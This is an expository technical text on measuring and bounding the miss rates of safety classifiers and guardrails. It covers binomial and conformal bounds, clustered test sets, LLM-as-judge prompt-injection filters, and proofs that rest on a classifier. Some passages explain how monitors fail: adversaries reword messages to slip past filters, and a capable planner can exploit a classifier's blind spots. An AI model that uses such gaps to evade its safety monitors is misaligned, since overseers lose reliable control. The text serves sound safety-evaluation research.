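Redwood Research's injury classifier missed two of 2,447 injurious passages, which gives a confidence interval for its miss rate of 0.01% to 0.30%. Even with this unusually large test set, the upper bound is about 30 times the lower bound.

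An evaluator who only needs an upper limit on the miss rate can work out in advance how many misses the test can allow. These are the smallest tests that support a 1% limit with 95% confidence.

| Misses allowed | Unsafe cases needed |
|---:|---:|
| 0 | 299 |
| 1 | 473 |
| 2 | 628 |
| 3 | 773 |
| 5 | 1,049 |

The classifier with a true miss rate of 0.5% would pass the first of these tests about 22% of the time and the last about 57%.

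The evaluator has to choose one row before starting. If the evaluator instead starts with 299 cases, extends the test to 473 after one miss, and extends it to 628 after a second, a classifier with a miss rate of exactly 1% will pass about 9% of the time, not 5%. Trying several classifiers on the same test and reporting the one that passes also raises the chance of a false pass. The simplest remedy is to divide the permitted error among the attempts, so that with 20 classifiers and a total of 5%, each must pass at 0.25%.

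These bounds account only for random sampling error. If some labels are wrong, the measured miss rate has a further error that the bounds don't cover.

### Related test cases

The binomial formulas assume that the test cases are independent. Test writers often produce many prompts from one template, and a classifier that misses one of them will probably miss others. The usual correction is the design effect. If each template supplies k prompts, and the classifier's misses within a template have correlation ρ, then

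design effect = 1 + (k − 1)ρ

and the effective sample size is the number of prompts divided by the design effect. For 3,000 unsafe prompts from 100 templates with a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 29 × 0.3 = 9.7, so they are worth about 309 independent prompts. A clean result on them would support a limit of roughly 1%, instead of 0.1%.

Kaur warns against putting an effective sample size into the Clopper–Pearson formula, which needs a count of independent trials, and recommends modelling the clustering directly, for example with a beta-binomial model. With no misses in the 3,000 prompts, a beta-binomial model with the same correlation gives an upper bound of about 0.45%, while a model in which the classifier misses about 30% of the prompts from a few templates and none from the others gives about 0.9%. A test with no misses can't show which model is right or how large the correlation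 is, so the evaluator has to take the correlation from earlier tests or assume a high value.

Adding templates helps much more than adding prompts per template. Three prompts from each of 1,000 templates, again with a correlation of 0.3, are equivalent to 1,875 independent prompts.

It can also be unclear what counts as a case. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports that four of 328 prompts led to a response judged more harmful than a reference refusal. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all. The exact confidence interval for the share of prompts that led to such a response is 0.3% to 3.1%. Users receive individual responses, however, and we can't calculate the share of responses that were harmful from the published numbers.

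### What testing cannot reach

Safety engineers faced this problem long before learned filters existed. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that statistical testing can't establish the reliability of life-critical software because it would take far too long. A common target for critical aircraft systems is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, supporting that target at 95% confidence would take three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years.

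Butler and Finelli also rejected the obvious ways around this problem. Reliability growth models extrapolate from how failures become rarer as programmers fix faults, but they also need too much testing. Engineers can instead run several separately written programs side by side, hoping they won't all fail at once. The benefit depends on the programs failing independently, and no feasible experiment can confirm that at such low failure rates.

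Two filters used one after another, each missing 1% of unsafe messages, would together miss 0.01% if their errors were unrelated. But filters trained on similar data tend to miss the same messages, so the combined miss rate is probably higher. Testing directly whether it is as low as 0.01% takes about 30,000 unsafe cases.

*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion about ultra-high dependability, also in 1993. It also says that the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software, while acknowledging that ultra-high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood calls the reliability levels that can be scientifically justified "relatively modest".

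Suppose that every miss rate from 0 to 100% seemed equally likely before the test, and that the filter then catches all n unsafe cases. The probability that it will also catch all of the next n is (n + 1)/(2n + 1), or about one half. A filter that has caught 3,000 unsafe messages without a miss therefore has only about an even chance of catching all of the next 3,000.

Most claims about safety filters are far less ambitious than those about aircraft. An ordinary project can support a limit of 1%, and a well-funded one can support 0.1%. But an operator who receives a million unsafe messages a year and must not miss any needs a miss rate below one in a million. Supporting that limit would take three million unsafe test cases, and finding them by random sampling in the running example would take three billion labels.

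Misses can also exist where a test has no cases. Kezins and Ekka (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, trained three toxicity classifiers that did well on ordinary measures such as recall. They then drew boxes around the points that represent known harmful prompts inside each classifier, and used formal verification to check whether the classifier would flag every point in a box. For all three classifiers, every arrangement of boxes they tried contained points that the classifier would not flag. This shows that a classifier can have high measured recall and still have large untested gaps. It doesn't prove that the classifiers miss real messages, since some of those points may not correspond to any text.

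### Evidence from before the test

One reply to Butler and Finelli is that evaluators already know something before the test begins. They may have tested an earlier version of the filter or know how similar filters performed, and Bayesian statistics can combine that knowledge with the new test results.

In the simplest case, the earlier evidence is equivalent to the filter catching 2,000 unsafe cases without a miss. To support an upper limit of 0.1% on the miss rate, the evaluator then needs the filter to catch only about 1,000 more unsafe cases without a miss, instead of 3,000. This holds only if the earlier evidence applies to the present filter. Retraining can introduce new misses, so a perfect record from last year's version may be much weaker evidence than its size suggests.

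Kaur sets out the same reasoning with odds. The odds after a test are the odds before it multiplied by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. Suppose a filter's miss rate is either 1% or 0.1%. The probability that it catches all 299 unsafe test cases is 5% if the miss rate is 1% and 74% if it is 0.1%, so that result multiplies the odds in favour of 0.1% by about 15. Even odds become 15 to 1, and odds of 10 to 1 become 150 to 1.

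By the same arithmetic, clean cases are much weaker evidence when both harm rates are low. For rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, Kaur finds that 520 clean cases shift the odds by a factor of only 1.3. The shift needed depends on the stakes. If deploying an unsafe system is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the odds start out even, the test has to shift them by a factor of 100, which takes 9,204 clean cases.

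Prior evidence can substantially reduce the number of unsafe test cases needed to support a modest claim about the miss rate. For an extreme claim, it can make up for a small test only if it is extremely strong, and the claim then rests almost entirely on the prior evidence rather than on the test. A developer's general confidence in its training methods isn't strong enough evidence for this.

### Letting a model label most of the cases

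Another reply is to make labels cheaper. In prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, a model labels every case and people label a random sample. The sample then serves to correct the model's average:

estimated unsafe share = average model label over all cases + average of (human label − model label) over the sample

The correction makes the estimate right on average even if the model is poor. How many human labels it saves depends on the variance of the differences between human and model labels. If the two nearly always agree, a small human-labelled sample is enough.

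The method works well for the 10,940 messages that the chatbot filter flags, of which 950 are unsafe. If a labelling model misses 10% of the unsafe messages and labels 1% of the safe ones as unsafe, it makes about 195 mistakes. The evaluator can then estimate the filter's precision with less than a quarter of the human labels otherwise needed.

For the misses, the same labelling model is almost useless. Among the 989,060 passed messages, 50 are unsafe. The model finds 45 of them but also labels about 9,900 safe messages as unsafe. The differences between human and model labels therefore vary far more than the human labels alone, and the evaluator would need about 200 times as many human labels as without the model. A refined version of the method gives the model's labels less weight when they are unreliable, but even at the best possible weight, it saves less than 0.5% of the human labels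 here.

The labelling model can help with misses only if it makes fewer mistakes on the passed messages than there are misses among them, which here means fewer than 50 in nearly a million. Better models may achieve this on clear-cut material. Until then, a model is more useful for choosing which passed messages people should label, as in Pinterest's system, than for replacing their labels.

*Noisy but Valid* (2026) tests whether a failure rate lies below a chosen limit, using a small set of cases with true labels and a larger set labelled by a language model. In one of its examples, a toxicity classifier, the failure rate counts every wrong verdict, so it can hide a high miss rate just as accuracy can.

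### Setting a threshold that limits misses

So far, the evaluator has measured the miss rate at a fixed threshold. Conformal prediction, a family of statistical methods, instead uses labelled unsafe cases to find a threshold for a chosen miss rate.

Suppose the calibration set contains 99 unsafe cases. The developer sorts them by the classifier's score and sets the threshold at the fifth-lowest, so that the classifier flags anything with that score or higher. Now a new unsafe case arrives. If it comes from the same source as the other 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. The classifier misses it only if its score is one of the five lowest, and the probability of that is 5/100, or 5%. (If scores can be tied, the probability may be lower.)

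For n unsafe calibration cases and a target miss rate ε, the developer sets the threshold at the k-th lowest score, where k is ε(n + 1) rounded down. The argument does not depend on how good the classifier is, but with a poor one, many safe cases will score above the threshold and cause false alarms.

The 5% is an average over all the calibration sets the developer might have drawn, and the miss rate for any one set may be higher or lower. In the example, it follows a Beta(5, 95) distribution, whose mean is 5%. About 44% of calibration sets lead to a miss rate above 5%, and one in 20 leads to a rate above roughly 9%. That 9% is also the exact 95% binomial upper bound for four misses in 99, the result the threshold gives on the calibration set itself. For 95% confidence that this particular threshold misses at most 5%, the developer has to use the second-lowest score instead of the fifth-lowest.

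The table gives the smallest number of unsafe calibration cases for each kind of promise, with the threshold at the lowest score.

| Limit on the miss rate | Holds on average over calibration sets | Holds with 95% confidence for a given set |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 |

### Warning systems for drivers and robots

Luo, Zhao and colleagues applied this method to warning systems in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (2023, first released in 2021). One system had to warn a driver when another road user was about to come too close. A model predicted where everyone would be, and the score was the predicted distance, weighted so that objects ahead of the car counted as closer than those beside it. A case was unsafe if the true distance later fell below a set limit. The researchers took one trajectory from each recorded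 driving scene, because trajectories within a scene are related.

The study had only 50 to 70 unsafe cases from the nuScenes driving dataset and about 50 from a Lyft dataset. Across 100 random splits of the data, the average miss rate stayed within one or two percentage points of the target. The false alarm rate on nuScenes was well below 1%.

The other system had to predict when a robot arm would fail to pick up an object. With a target miss rate of 5%, it missed 5% of failures and raised false alarms on 11% of successful grasps. With a target of 10%, it missed 10% of failures and raised false alarms on 4% of successful grasps. Luo and colleagues then replaced the score with random numbers. The miss rate still met its target, but the system raised false alarms on 90% to 95% of successful grasps.

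An exact calculation requires only 59 unsafe cases to support a 5% limit on the miss rate with 95% confidence. Luo and colleagues put the figure for standard statistical learning at about 600 because their formula uses Hoeffding's inequality, which is very loose for low error rates. Their comparison therefore overstates the advantage of the conformal method. Its minimum of 19 cases is a modest reduction from 59, and its guarantee is weaker.

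They also describe the variation between their trials as very low, but for a target of 6% on the Lyft data, the variance was 0.0014, a standard deviation of 3.7 percentage points. Some of that variation probably comes from the limited number of unsafe cases in each test. Even so, a developer who calibrated the system once could easily end up with a miss rate near 10%.

In both systems, a measurement decided what was unsafe. Feldman and colleagues used human judgement in one experiment. They simulated 200 flights in which a drone's controller used camera images to steer through a gate. One member of the research team watched the videos and stopped 45 flights in which the drone seemed to have veered too far off course. The researchers fitted the warning system to 30 of the stopped flights and 100 of the others.

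The distance to the nearest stored stop needs a slightly different calibration from an ordinary score, because the same 30 stops both define the unsafe region and set its size. For each stop, Feldman and colleagues calculate the distance to the nearest of the other 29. They sort these 30 distances and, for a target miss rate of 10%, use the 28th smallest as the alert distance. They prove that a new stop will then lie within that distance of a stored one with at least 90% probability, again on average over the data. In a refined version, the score also uses the distance to the nearest safe state, which reduces false alarms.

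Reusing the data matters when there is little of it. The obstacle experiment had 25 unsafe flights. An ordinary random forest classifier separated safe from unsafe flights about as well, but the researchers had to set aside ten of the 25 to calibrate it. With ten cases, the lowest miss rate they could guarantee was 1/11, or about 9%. With all 25, it was 1/26, or about 4%.

Over 20 random divisions of the gate flights, the average miss rate stayed below the target for every method the researchers used to convert the images into numbers. Each division left only 15 stopped flights for testing, so a single miss changed the rate by almost seven percentage points. The guarantee also applies only to one person's judgement of which flights to stop. A more cautious annotator would have stopped other flights, and the system might miss more than 10% of those.

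### Text filters in 2026

Researchers have recently begun to apply these methods to text. In *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails*, Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026) used written instructions to turn general language models into filters. The filters screened for prompt injection (hidden instructions meant to hijack another model), leaked system prompts and disclosures of private information. Because their only outputs were "block" and "allow", there was no threshold to adjust, so the researchers adjusted the filters' instructions instead.

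A program wrote 20 versions of the instructions. The researchers tested each one on labelled attacks that the program had not seen and calculated an exact upper bound on its miss rate. They allowed a 10% chance of error in total, or 0.5% per version. They then chose the version that passed the most harmless text among those whose bound met the target.

When few attacks are available for testing, a filter can miss only a few of them and still be certified. The smaller of the two prompt-injection datasets supplied 149 attacks for certification. To meet a target miss rate of 10%, a version of the filter's instructions could miss at most five of them, or 3.4%. In four of the 12 prompt-injection settings, no version qualified. Another method, which rewrote the instructions in response to earlier results and limited what the search could learn from the certification set, found a qualifying version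 in all 12. However, with the older model GPT-4o-mini and a target of 10%, the chosen filter missed 2% of attacks in the larger dataset but blocked 42% of the harmless texts.

In every setting where a version qualified, its miss rate on fresh test cases was at or below the target. Jawad and colleagues also repeated the whole procedure on 50 random splits of the larger dataset, each with about 360 attacks for certification. The table compares their results with those of the robot and driving studies.

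| Study | What made a case unsafe | Unsafe cases used | Target miss rate | Average measured miss rate |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Luo and colleagues, driving | measured distance | about 50–70 | 2% to 10% | within 1–2 points of target |
| Feldman and colleagues, gate | a person stopped the flight | 30 | several | below target |
| Jawad and colleagues, prompt injection | dataset label | about 360 | 20% | 9% |
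| Jawad and colleagues, prompt injection | dataset label | about 360 | 30% | 15% |

The measured rates in the last two rows are about half the targets because Jawad and colleagues required high confidence that each filter would meet its target, whereas the guarantees in the other two studies hold only on average. The targets are loose, since few operators would accept a filter that may miss one attack in five.

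Other recent methods offer statistical guarantees, but not on the miss rate. For example, *ConformalGuard* (2026) limits false alarms in a phishing email filter, but not how many phishing emails the filter passes.

*CORA* (2026), a method for AI agents that operate a phone, limits the share of all actions that are both harmful and carried out. The equivalent figure for the chatbot filter is 50 in a million, or 0.005%. With no filter at all it would be 0.1%, so a filter that missed every unsafe case would still meet a guarantee of "at most 1%", the example in *CORA*.

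*C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) bounds the risk that a language model produces unsafe text, but it defines risk by the score of the safety classifier that supervises the model. If the classifier wrongly scores a dangerous answer as safe, the bound counts that answer as safe too. The bound may be a useful limit on how often the classifier would flag the model's output, but it is not evidence of how often the classifier misses unsafe text.

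### New cases must resemble the old ones

Every bound in this section depends on new unsafe cases coming from the same source as the labelled ones. The binomial bounds require independent draws from one distribution. Conformal methods require only exchangeability, a slightly weaker condition under which every ordering of the new case and the calibration cases is equally likely.

Failures can still come in groups even if each new case is exchangeable with the test cases. Luo and colleagues give the example of a company with a large fleet of cars. Each driver may have a 95% chance of a warning before a dangerous situation, but many warnings could fail together on a day of unusual weather. These grouped failures matter a great deal to the company but little to an individual driver, who will rarely be in a dangerous situation.

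As with measured error rates, the guarantee still holds if the proportion of unsafe cases changes, but it can fail if the mix of kinds of unsafe case changes. Feldman and colleagues tested this by collecting crashes only from drones that started in one half of a room. The target miss rate was 5%, but the actual rate rose sharply as more test flights started in the other half. When a quarter of the collected crashes came from the other half, the miss rate stayed close to 5% however the test flights were split between the two halves.

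This assumption is hard to defend for text filters. People who want to get past a filter change their wording when it blocks them, so their next messages don't resemble the calibration cases. Kaur notes that a clean result on one distribution of prompts does not bound the harm rate under another, unless we know something about how the two are related. Jawad and colleagues also say that a change in the mix of attacks, the users or the underlying model can invalidate their certificate.

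Some methods are designed to maintain a guarantee as the cases change. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) tested one on a classifier that sorted prompts into a safe class and 13 categories of risk. The classifier was trained only on plainly worded prompts, and its accuracy fell from 79% on those to 59% on prompts rewritten to evade a filter. The method produces a set of possible labels for each prompt, and its coverage, the share of sets that include the right label, stayed above the guaranteed level. But a set can contain both "safe" and a category of risk, and the operator then still has to decide whether to let the prompt through.

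## How a missed unsafe state breaks a guarantee built on the classifier

To prove that a whole system is safe, an engineer often has to define "unsafe" as whatever the classifier flags. The engineer might then prove that a robot never enters a flagged state, or that a chatbot never sends a flagged answer. Either proof can be correct while the robot runs somebody over or the chatbot gives dangerous instructions, because neither covers the unsafe cases that the classifier misses. To turn the proof into a claim about harm, the engineer has to add the probability that the classifier misses at least one unsafe case. Over a long period of use, that probability can be far larger than the miss rate.

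### Adding the misses to the proof

Suppose a system can cause harm only by entering an unsafe state. The classifier either flags that state or passes it. If it flags the state, the system has done something that the proof rules out, or permits only with some small probability α. If it passes the state, the classifier has missed. Harm requires at least one of these events, so

P(harm) ≤ α + P(at least one miss among the unsafe states the system meets)

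A better proof reduces only α. If an engineer proves that the chatbot in the running example never answers a flagged message, α is zero. But in a million messages, the filter still passes 50 unsafe ones, and the chatbot could answer all of them.

False alarms don't appear in the formula, provided the system's response to a flag is safe. A chatbot can usually refuse without hurting anyone, but a car that brakes hard on a motorway because of a false alarm may cause an accident. The formula then needs a third term.

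The probability of at least one miss grows with use. If the system meets N unsafe states and the classifier misses each one independently with probability m, then

P(at least one miss) = 1 − (1 − m)^N

If the classifier misses 0.1% of unsafe states and the system encounters 1,000 of them, the chance of at least one miss is 1 − 0.999^1,000, or 63%. Reducing that chance to 1% requires a miss rate of 0.001%, and supporting that rate takes about 300,000 unsafe test cases without a miss.

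| Miss rate | Chance of at least one miss in 1,000 dangerous encounters |
|---:|---:|
| 1% | 99.996% |
| 0.1% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 9.5% |
| 0.001% | 1.0% |

The misses may also be related. If they all came from one blind spot that affected either every encounter or none, the chance of any miss would be only 0.1%, but if the blind spot were present, the classifier would miss all 1,000 cases. The expected number of misses is one whether or not they are related. An engineer who doesn't know how the misses are related can say only that the chance of at least one miss is no more than the sum of the individual probabilities, N × m, which here is an uninformative 100%.

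*Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) uses test results to argue for the safety of a component that recognises stop signs. The component meets its target if it misses fewer than 149 of 100,000 test images of stop signs. A component with a true miss rate of 0.148% would still have a 77% chance of missing at least one of the next 1,000 signs, if its misses were independent. Each sign appears in many successive images as a car approaches, which should help, though an overgrown sign may be hard to recognise in all of them. The argument holds only where the test images are representative, in this case on public streets in Germany.

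### Learned terms in a formal specification

Engineers could avoid this problem if they could write down exactly what "unsafe" means. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss how far that is possible in their proposal for guaranteed safe AI, which has three parts: a world model that predicts the effects of a system's actions, a specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves how far the system meets the specification in that model. They rank specifications from level 0, which has no specification, to level 7, which would encode everything people might want. At level 4, the specification is a set of logical rules in which neural networks supply the meaning of certain human concepts.

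A level 4 rule for a household robot might forbid its arm to move faster than 20 centimetres per second within a metre of a person. Speed and distance have exact definitions, but "person" means whatever a trained network classifies as one. If the network misses a child under a blanket, the robot can hit the child at full speed without breaking the rule.

Learned terms, like learned classifiers, are useful because some concepts are hard to define. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice, where the harm can depend on many facts about the world. A rule against advice that the chatbot believes to be harmful would require a reliable way to extract beliefs from a neural network. With learned terms, a network can learn the concept from examples, and people can still inspect the surrounding logic and prove things about it.

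The ranking reflects how much safety each kind of specification would provide if it worked. A level 4 specification provides that safety only if its learned terms are right. Dalrymple and colleagues warn about proxies, which are measurable stand-ins for concepts such as harm, and conclude that a specification may have to be highly accurate, especially for a system that plans well. A proxy may match people's judgement in ordinary situations but stop matching it once a system optimises against the proxy, an effect known as Goodhart's law. A safety classifier is such a proxy, and a capable planner may find the unsafe states it misses just by looking for the fastest way to a goal.

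They also want specifications that a system can satisfy completely, so that it has no reason to keep pushing for a better score. This removes some of the pressure, but the system usually has another objective. A delivery robot that has fully satisfied "avoid flagged areas" still saves time by cutting through a dangerous area that the classifier fails to flag.

The paper's calculation for errors in the world model also applies to learned terms. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each of n steps, a specification that holds in the model will hold in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an ε of 0.1% and 1,000 steps, this lower bound is 37%. If a learned term had the same error rate per step, and the two kinds of error were independent, the bound would fall to about 14%.

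Hand-written specifications avoid learned terms. Dalrymple and colleagues put them at level 3 if they cover limited properties and at level 6 if they are comprehensive. Engineers already write the limited kind for aircraft controllers and medical devices. The paper lists other promising uses, such as preventing anyone from logging in to a computer without the right credentials, but nobody has written a specification of "harmful advice" by hand.

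A specification can also be deliberately conservative, so that satisfying it is enough for safety but not necessary. Many factories surround a robot arm with light beams and stop the arm when anything interrupts them. This rule doesn't need a definition of "person", but it also stops the arm for a cardboard box. For general-purpose AI, Dalrymple and colleagues mention requiring that a system have no incentive to influence the outside world, which would rule out much of what people want from the system.

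They also suggest defining safety for the whole system instead of for each part. Engineers can specify exactly that a car must not collide with anything, without defining what it means for its camera software to recognise an object correctly. But a proof that the car won't collide still needs an assumption about what the camera software misses, so the proof still depends on the miss rate, which is now part of the world model.

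*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) describes a method that needs no written constraint. It weighs many theories by their prior plausibility and by how well they explain the data, and rejects an action if the estimated probability of harm is too high. The method could therefore reject an action that a single classifier would confidently pass, because the action is harmful under a rival theory. But it can't give weight to a theory that nobody included.

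### Putting the classifier's error rates into the guarantee

Engineers have not managed to prove complex machines such as self-driving cars safe in every possible situation. *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (2025) attributes this to the amount of computation and to the excessive caution that such proofs demand, and argues for probabilistic guarantees instead. Kim and colleagues propose a guarantee of this kind that takes the classifier's errors into account. The user states a constraint on the system's actions and the highest acceptable probability r of breaking it:

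P(the action breaks the constraint) ≤ r

This is called a chance constraint. The system can't evaluate it directly if the constraint is something like "the answer is harmless". A classifier, which Kim and colleagues call the safety classification model, therefore judges each candidate action, and the system requires that

P(the action breaks the constraint, given the verdict) ≤ r

The system chooses the action that best serves its objective from those that meet this condition. If none meet it, the system falls back on a default, such as braking or declining to answer.

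To estimate the conditional probability, Kim and colleagues use labelled cases that they call internal test data. They count how often the classifier gives each verdict on unsafe and on safe cases, and combine these rates using Bayes' rule. For a passed action, with miss rate m, false alarm rate f and prevalence π,

P(unsafe, given a pass) = πm / [πm + (1 − π)(1 − f)]

This is the unsafe share among passes, except that the user supplies π as a prior. Suppose a chatbot drafts several answers to each message, and 10% of all drafts are unsafe. If the classifier misses 5% of unsafe drafts and flags 1% of safe ones, then 0.56% of the drafts it passes are unsafe, which satisfies a limit of 1%.

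The system also trains on the internal test data, so the classifier will probably do better on these cases than on new ones. Kim and colleagues compensate with "conservative testing". They draw a ball of radius ξ around the classifier's raw output for each test case, and allow for the possibility that its output on a similar new case lies anywhere in the ball. A case might pass if any point in its ball would give a pass, and definitely passes only if every point would. The bound is then

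P(unsafe, given a pass) ≤ πm⁺ / [πm⁻ + (1 − π)s⁻]

where m⁺ is the share of unsafe test cases that might pass, m⁻ the share that definitely pass, and s⁻ the share of safe test cases that definitely pass.

Suppose the classifier passes 50 of 1,000 unsafe cases, 20 of them by less than ξ, and flags another 30 by less than ξ. Then m⁺ is 8% and m⁻ is 3%. If 95% of the safe cases definitely pass and the prior is still 10%, the bound is 0.93%, compared with the earlier estimate of 0.56%.

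Kim and colleagues prove that the true rates lie between the upper and lower versions if three conditions hold. The space of inputs must satisfy what they call "mild conditions", the internal test data must be close enough to real inputs, and ξ must be large enough. The required ξ depends on the quality of the test data and on the classifier's Lipschitz constant, which limits how much its output can change for a given change in its input. Roughly, if every real input lies within distance d of a test case with the same label, and the Lipschitz constant is L, the classifier's outputs for the two differ by at most L × d, so a ξ of that size should be enough.

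### Three experiments and a scaling law

Kim and colleagues tested the method on production planning, a simulated robot and a chatbot. In the April 2025 version of the paper, they report that the method was safer than existing ones at the lowest thresholds, with similar or better performance.

| Experiment | What counted as unsafe | Source of the labels | Reported improvement in safety |
|---|---|---|---:|
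| Production planning | making a product when demand for it was below 3 | recorded demand | up to 28 times |
| Simulated robot | an action that led into an unsafe region within 60 time steps | simulator | up to 412 times |
| Chatbot | a harmful answer | a pretrained cost model | up to 3.7 times |

For production planning, the system used past demand to set the output of four products. The data was divided into four equal parts: a training set, a validation set, and an internal test set for each. Violations stayed below the chosen threshold, and revenue was higher than with the alternatives, especially when few violations were allowed.

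The robot had to reach a goal while avoiding unsafe regions, and braked as hard as possible when every candidate action looked too risky. With 10 million internal test cases, its collision rate fell below 0.01% at some thresholds. None of the other methods reached that level, including versions trained three times as long.

In the chatbot experiment, a small language model, OPT-1.3B, generated 16 answers to each prompt, and a smaller model evaluated them. If no answer was acceptable, the chatbot returned an apology instead of an answer. The share of harmful answers stayed below every threshold tested. Kim and colleagues describe the overall gains more cautiously in the discussion section of a May 2025 revision, as "up to order-of-magnitude".

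They also prove a scaling law for the amount of internal test data needed to keep both error rates below α:

N ≤ A × α^(−d)

Here A is a constant and d is the number of measurements in an input. The April version describes the requirement as inversely proportional to the safety threshold, but that follows from the formula only if d is 1. Halving the error rates multiplies the bound by 1,024 with ten measurements, and by more than 10¹⁸ with 60. The formula is an upper limit, so the amount of data needed may be far smaller, as the experiments suggest. But it gives little reassurance about text, where an input consists of a great many numbers.

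By comparison, an evaluator with a separate test set needs about 3/m unsafe cases to support a miss rate of m, however complicated the inputs are. That figure covers only checking a finished classifier, while the scaling law also covers making it accurate. Even so, it is a good reason to keep some labelled cases out of training.

### What the guarantee assumes

The calculation treats the labels as correct. In an earlier example, annotators missed many of the same unsafe cases as the classifier, so a true miss rate of 8% looked like 2.2%. With a prior of 10% and a false alarm rate of 1%, the formula then gives 0.25% as the share of passed cases that are unsafe, when the true share is 0.89%. A limit of 0.5% would appear to be met when it had been exceeded. The radius ξ doesn't correct this, because it allows for changes in the classifier's output, not for wrong labels. In the chatbot experiment,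 the guarantee limits how often the cost model would classify an answer as harmful, which may differ from how often people would.

The user also needs an accurate prior. If 20% of the drafts in the example are unsafe instead of 10%, the unsafe share among passes rises from 0.56% to 1.25%, which breaks the 1% limit. The prior is also an average over all prompts. When someone asks for something dangerous, perhaps 90% of the drafts are unsafe, and at the same error rates, 31% of the passed drafts would be unsafe. The guarantee could therefore hold on average while giving almost no protection in the conversations where people need it most.

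It is harder to judge whether ξ is large enough. Kim and colleagues used 0.005 for production planning, 100,000 divided by the number of internal test cases for the robot, and twice that for the chatbot. With ten times as much data, the last two shrink to a tenth. But the distance from a new input to its nearest test case usually shrinks much more slowly. In ten dimensions, reducing it to a tenth takes about 10¹⁰ times as many cases. A radius inversely proportional to the number of test cases therefore seems hard to justify for inputs with more than one dimension. The thresholds still held in the experiments, perhaps because the classifiers had not overfitted much.

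A radius ξ that is too small can produce unjustified confidence. Suppose the internal test data contains only 20 unsafe cases and the classifier flags all of them by more than ξ. Then m⁺ and the calculated probability of harm are both zero, even though the exact binomial upper bound on the miss rate is 14%. The theorem avoids this contradiction only by requiring a larger ξ when data is scarce.

Finally, the limit applies to each decision separately. A robot that is allowed a 0.01% risk with every action has up to a 10% chance of doing something unsafe at least once over 1,000 actions.

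*On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017) warned about constraints that depend on whether a system believes, based on its data, that a solution is safe. Such a system can return unsafe solutions with high probability, because the data that misleads it about safety also determines which solutions it may choose. The paper recommends requiring that the algorithm return a safe solution with high probability over the data it might receive. Algorithms that meet this requirement are called Seldonian.

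*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) applies the idea to language models. Its algorithm trains a candidate model on some of the prompts and keeps the rest for a safety test. If the test can't confirm that the model's expected harmfulness is low enough, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found". Keeping prompts for the test leaves less data for training, but the method needs no radius to make up for reusing the test cases. The test still depends on how accurately the developers measure harmfulness.

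### Robots that switch to a backup

An older method from robotics limits how many of the classifier's classifications can matter. Park and colleagues applied it in 2020 to a robot whose learned controller drove well towards its goal but often hit furniture. A state is recoverable if the robot can follow the learned controller for one more step and then still stop safely. Under the override rule, the robot follows the controller in recoverable states and brakes in all others. If it starts in a recoverable state and always identifies recoverable states correctly, it never crashes.

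A robot that sees only through a camera doesn't know this, so Park and colleagues trained a neural network to predict from the image whether the state was unrecoverable. Once the robot brakes, it doesn't go back to the learned controller. It can therefore crash only if the classifier passes the first unrecoverable state on its route. An earlier flag would have stopped the robot safely, and a flag in that state would still have been in time. This gives

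P(crash) ≤ P(the controller alone would get into danger) × P(the classifier passes the first unrecoverable state)

Each run depends on at most one critical verdict, however many images the robot sees on the way.

Park and colleagues calculated exact binomial limits for both factors from simulated runs. They then chose the threshold that interrupted the robot least while keeping the product below a target. The result holds with 99% confidence in their main experiment. The remaining 1% is the chance that the calibration runs were misleading, which is in addition to the permitted risk of a crash.

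Tests of the method used AI Habitat, a simulator of building interiors. The controller was unsafe in about 70% of runs, so to keep the risk of a crash below 10%, the classifier could miss at most about 14% of the critical states (0.7 × 0.14 ≈ 0.1). The calibrated robot stayed within the 10% limit, though it often stopped before reaching its goal. With the usual threshold of 0.5, the robot exceeded the limit.

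This guarantee covers one controller paired with one classifier. If engineers replaced the controller with one that got into danger in 90% of runs, the same classifier, with its 14% miss rate, would allow a crash risk of nearly 13%. A new controller might also get into danger in places where the classifier misses more often. Park and colleagues exclude such changes in the distribution of cases and the difference between the simulator and a real building.

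### Safe regions computed from learned failures

For some systems, checking the next step isn't enough, because a mistake may become unavoidable long before anything goes wrong. Engineers then use reachability analysis to compute a safe region, from which the system can avoid failure indefinitely if it acts well. The calculation starts with a function ℓ that is negative in every failure state, and finds a value V for each state x:

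V(x) = the smaller of ℓ(x) and the highest V that any action can reach from x

If V is negative at a state, the system will fail from there whatever it does. All other states make up the safe region, and a filter intervenes when the system is about to leave it.

If a classifier supplies ℓ, a single missed failure can move the boundary a long way. A car travelling down a narrow lane at 10 metres per second, with brakes that slow it by 5 metres per second every second, needs 10 metres to stop. If the classifier misses a fallen pallet one metre deep, the calculation wrongly counts that metre and the 10 metres before it as safe, so the filter never brakes for the pallet. At 20 metres per second, it wrongly counts 41 metres as safe. If the classifier detects the pallet but places its near edge a metre too far away, the car brakes a metre too late and hits the pallet at about 3 metres per second.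 In both cases the calculation is correct for the failures the classifier supplied.

*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) describes how researchers have extended these filters to robots that plan from camera images. A learned world model compresses each image into a list of numbers, called a latent, and predicts how the latent will change. Nakamura and colleagues (2025) built a filter that learns a reachability value for each latent and switches to a backup controller when necessary. Seo and colleagues (2025) found that such a filter can still accept an action that leads to failure.

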